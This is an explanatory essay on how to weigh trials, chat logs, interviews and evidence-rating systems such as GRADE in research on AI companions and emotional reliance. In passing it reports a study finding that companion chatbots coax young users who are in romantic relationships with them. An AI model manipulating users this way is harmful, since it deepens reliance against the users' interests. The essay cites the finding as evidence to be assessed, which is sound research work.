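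When two results conflict, researchers should first check whether they involve the same people, outcome and comparison. If they do, which one to trust depends on the claim, and a compromise between the two is rarely sensible. A trial is better evidence of an average effect, a chat log is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and an interview is better evidence of what those words meant to the user.

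### Whether a causal claim needs both correlation and mechanism

Some philosophers argue that establishing a causal claim normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors, and that a mechanism links them. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed this view, now called evidential pluralism, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007).

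Each kind of evidence covers a weakness of the other. Heavy chatbot use and loneliness may be correlated because a third factor, such as a recent divorce, causes both. Evidence of how chatbot use leads to loneliness makes that explanation less plausible. But evidence of one mechanism does not establish an overall effect, because another mechanism may cancel it out. A chatbot might replace some of a shy person's conversations with friends but also give them the confidence to start others.

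Critics object that people can know something works without knowing how. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands, and the death rate fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he had no convincing mechanism, and more women died. Mechanisms can also be persuasive but wrong. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can kill. A large trial in the late 1980s found that patients on the drugs were more likely to die.

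Defenders reply that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not a full account of it. A large, well-run trial can then supply evidence of both correlation and mechanism, because it rules out most explanations other than an effect of the treatment. This reply accounts for the Semmelweis case but makes the requirement much less demanding. If one excellent trial can satisfy it, evidential pluralism does not require interviews. The requirement matters most when trials are small, flawed or impossible, as they often are in research on AI.

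Evidence of mechanism can also be quantitative. Zhao and colleagues tested statistically whether changes in people's social lives after one week accounted for later changes in loneliness. They estimated that 0.025 standard deviations of the reduction in loneliness came through more time spent socialising and, in a separate analysis, 0.054 through greater satisfaction with social life. These estimates are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much participants socialised or how satisfied they were with their social lives. The participant who asked a relative for a recipe instead of asking ChatGPT provides qualitative evidence of the same mechanism. Engineers can also establish a mechanism without interviews, by altering a model's internal activity.

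People who cite evidential pluralism in favour of interviews must therefore also argue that interviews are a good way to discover the relevant mechanism. Interviews often are for emotional reliance, because part of the mechanism is what users think and feel. They would be a poor way to discover why a model gives different answers to the same question.

### How much a second study should change a belief

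The value of a second study also depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain chatbot design increases emotional reliance. A trial then produces a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Interviews produce a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true. These figures are called likelihood ratios, and the arithmetic is the same as for the clues in process tracing. It is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

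Odds at the start = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

Odds after the trial = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%

Odds after the interviews = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, a probability of 60%

The last step assumes that the interviews and the trial are independent apart from the truth of the claim, which they may not be. Suppose the interviewees came from the trial, and those given the new design happened to be going through a difficult winter. That would raise their dependence scores and make their interviews bleaker, even if the design had no effect. Perhaps, once the trial's result is known, 90% of such interviews would be expected to be bleak if the claim were true and 75% if it were false. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 2 to 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2.

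| Likelihood ratio of the interviews, given the trial | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 2 (independent) | 60% |
| 1.2 (partly the same evidence) | 47% |
| 1 (nothing new) | 43% |
| 0.5 (the interviews count against the claim) | 27% |

Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared participants. If people have read that chatbots are addictive, they may describe ordinary habits as addiction both in a questionnaire and to an interviewer, even if the two studies use different people.

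Real cases are often in between. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Its conclusion, that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, fits with Zhao and colleagues' result. The agreement is more impressive because the participants and designs were different. But four researchers worked on both studies, and both teams were interested in whether AI displaces human contact. The same finding from a third team that expected the opposite would add more support.

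Researchers seldom know these ratios, so nobody should take a figure like 60% too seriously, but the calculation is still useful for planning. A researcher who wants to explain a trial's result should interview its participants. One who wants to confirm the result should usually recruit different people and measure reliance in another way.

### Rating confidence in each kind of evidence

Medicine has a more practical system, called GRADE, which organisations such as the World Health Organization use to rate evidence about treatments. Reviewers collect all the studies of one outcome and rate their confidence in the estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high and observational evidence at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unpublished results are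 probably missing. They can raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller.

Simon Lewin and colleagues introduced a counterpart for qualitative research, GRADE-CERQual, in 2015. Reviewers use it to rate how reasonably a finding from a review of qualitative studies represents what they are interested in. Every finding starts at high confidence, and reviewers then consider the studies' methods, how well the finding fits the data, whether the data are rich and plentiful enough, and how closely the people and settings match the question.

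GRADE and GRADE-CERQual use the same four confidence labels but define them differently. Moderate confidence in GRADE means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, while in GRADE-CERQual it means the finding is probably a reasonable account of the phenomenon. So reviewers can report both ratings side by side, but they can't average them.

GRADE would give two findings from the same chatbot experiment different starting ratings, a distinction that press reports often miss. Fang and colleagues' comparison of voice and text would start at high because it is randomised, while their finding about heavy users would start at low because it is observational. Reviewers might lower the first rating because so many people left the study, and because five minutes a day with ChatGPT is only indirect evidence about romantic companions. They should hesitate to raise the second on the grounds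 that reliance grew with use, since reliance may itself increase use.

GRADE-CERQual is meant for findings that several studies share, so reviewers would have to look for the same behaviour in other interviews and chat logs before rating Chen and Hiniker's finding about coaxing companions. The chat excerpts are unusually rich, and the finding is highly relevant to young people in romantic relationships with AI, but the study covered only 16 people, many of them recruited from online communities.

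AI researchers could adapt both systems to assess evidence about effects on people. Models change so quickly that reviewers might mark down nearly every trial as indirect, leaving policymakers with mostly "low" ratings and little idea which studies to prefer. Neither system was designed for benchmarks or for a single transcript of a model misbehaving. The systems' lists of questions would probably be more useful than the final grades. A reviewer who has to state separately whether a study is biased, imprecise or about the wrong people can't dismiss it just because it is small or qualitative.

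### What official frameworks accept

The main official documents on AI risk allow qualitative evidence. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organisations to assess risks with "quantitative, qualitative, or mixed-method tools". It also advises them to consult users and affected communities where necessary, and to document risks they cannot measure. It warns that the fact that a risk is hard to measure does not show whether it is high or low.

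The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more detailed. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and lists interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information about how these models affect people. Signatories also have to run model evaluations, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. They then estimate the probability and severity of harm, which may be expressed in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative terms.

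"Qualitative" in that last rule means that a company may describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of giving a percentage; it does not refer to interviews or fieldwork. A company could base that word entirely on benchmark scores, or base a percentage partly on interviews with experts. A rule that permits qualitative estimates therefore doesn't settle whether anyone has to listen to users.

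The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, summarises research for policymakers rather than setting rules for companies. It treats the evidence on the effects of AI companions as mixed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose ineffective measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm. According to Bo and colleagues, the 2025 edition called for records of how much harm deepfakes cause and for experiments on AI manipulation. Both are mainly quantitative and would fill real gaps.

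None of these documents contains a rule for weighing an interview study against a benchmark or a trial, so a company can use qualitative evidence and still give it almost no weight. It could interview 50 users, describe their experiences in an appendix and decide whether to release a model based only on test scores. The European code may encourage this, because it normally calls for measurable risk levels based on what models can do. A dangerous capability fits such a level more easily than a user's account of slowly losing touch with friends. Emotional reliance is also not among the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, although companies must look for other risks too.

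Regulators could give qualitative evidence a definite role without treating it as a measure of prevalence. For example, they could require a company to investigate any serious harm that several users independently describe in interviews, and to explain in writing if it then releases the product unchanged. The company could not ignore the interviews just because they don't show how common the harm is.

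### Human-washing

A stricter requirement could also encourage "human-washing", or research with people done only for show. Bo and colleagues worry that conferences and funders will make research with people a checklist item before AI researchers have learned to do it well. The term resembles "participation washing", which critics of machine learning use to describe consulting people without giving them real influence.

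Suppose a company interviews ten satisfied customers about its companion app a week before a launch that their answers cannot delay. It quotes three of them in a safety report and changes nothing. The quotations may be accurate, but the company never interviewed people who had come to rely on the app or had left it in distress.

A large trial can be human-washing too. A company might randomly assign 5,000 people to use its app for two days, find no increase in dependence and announce that the app is safe. But the kind of reliance that Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described takes longer than two days to develop. One sociotechnical researcher told Bo and colleagues that some human studies "aren't credible" because their methods do not answer the research question.

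Small studies are not necessarily superficial. Romero-Severson and colleagues had only ten participants, but they said plainly that the pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, and they used their observations to recommend changes to future studies. They also disclosed that experts helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rates.

Readers can look for similar signs elsewhere. The researchers should have included people likely to experience the harm, and they should be able to name a result that would have changed their conclusion. If the numbers and the interviews disagreed, the report should include both, because a company that publishes only the results that suit it has not combined its evidence.
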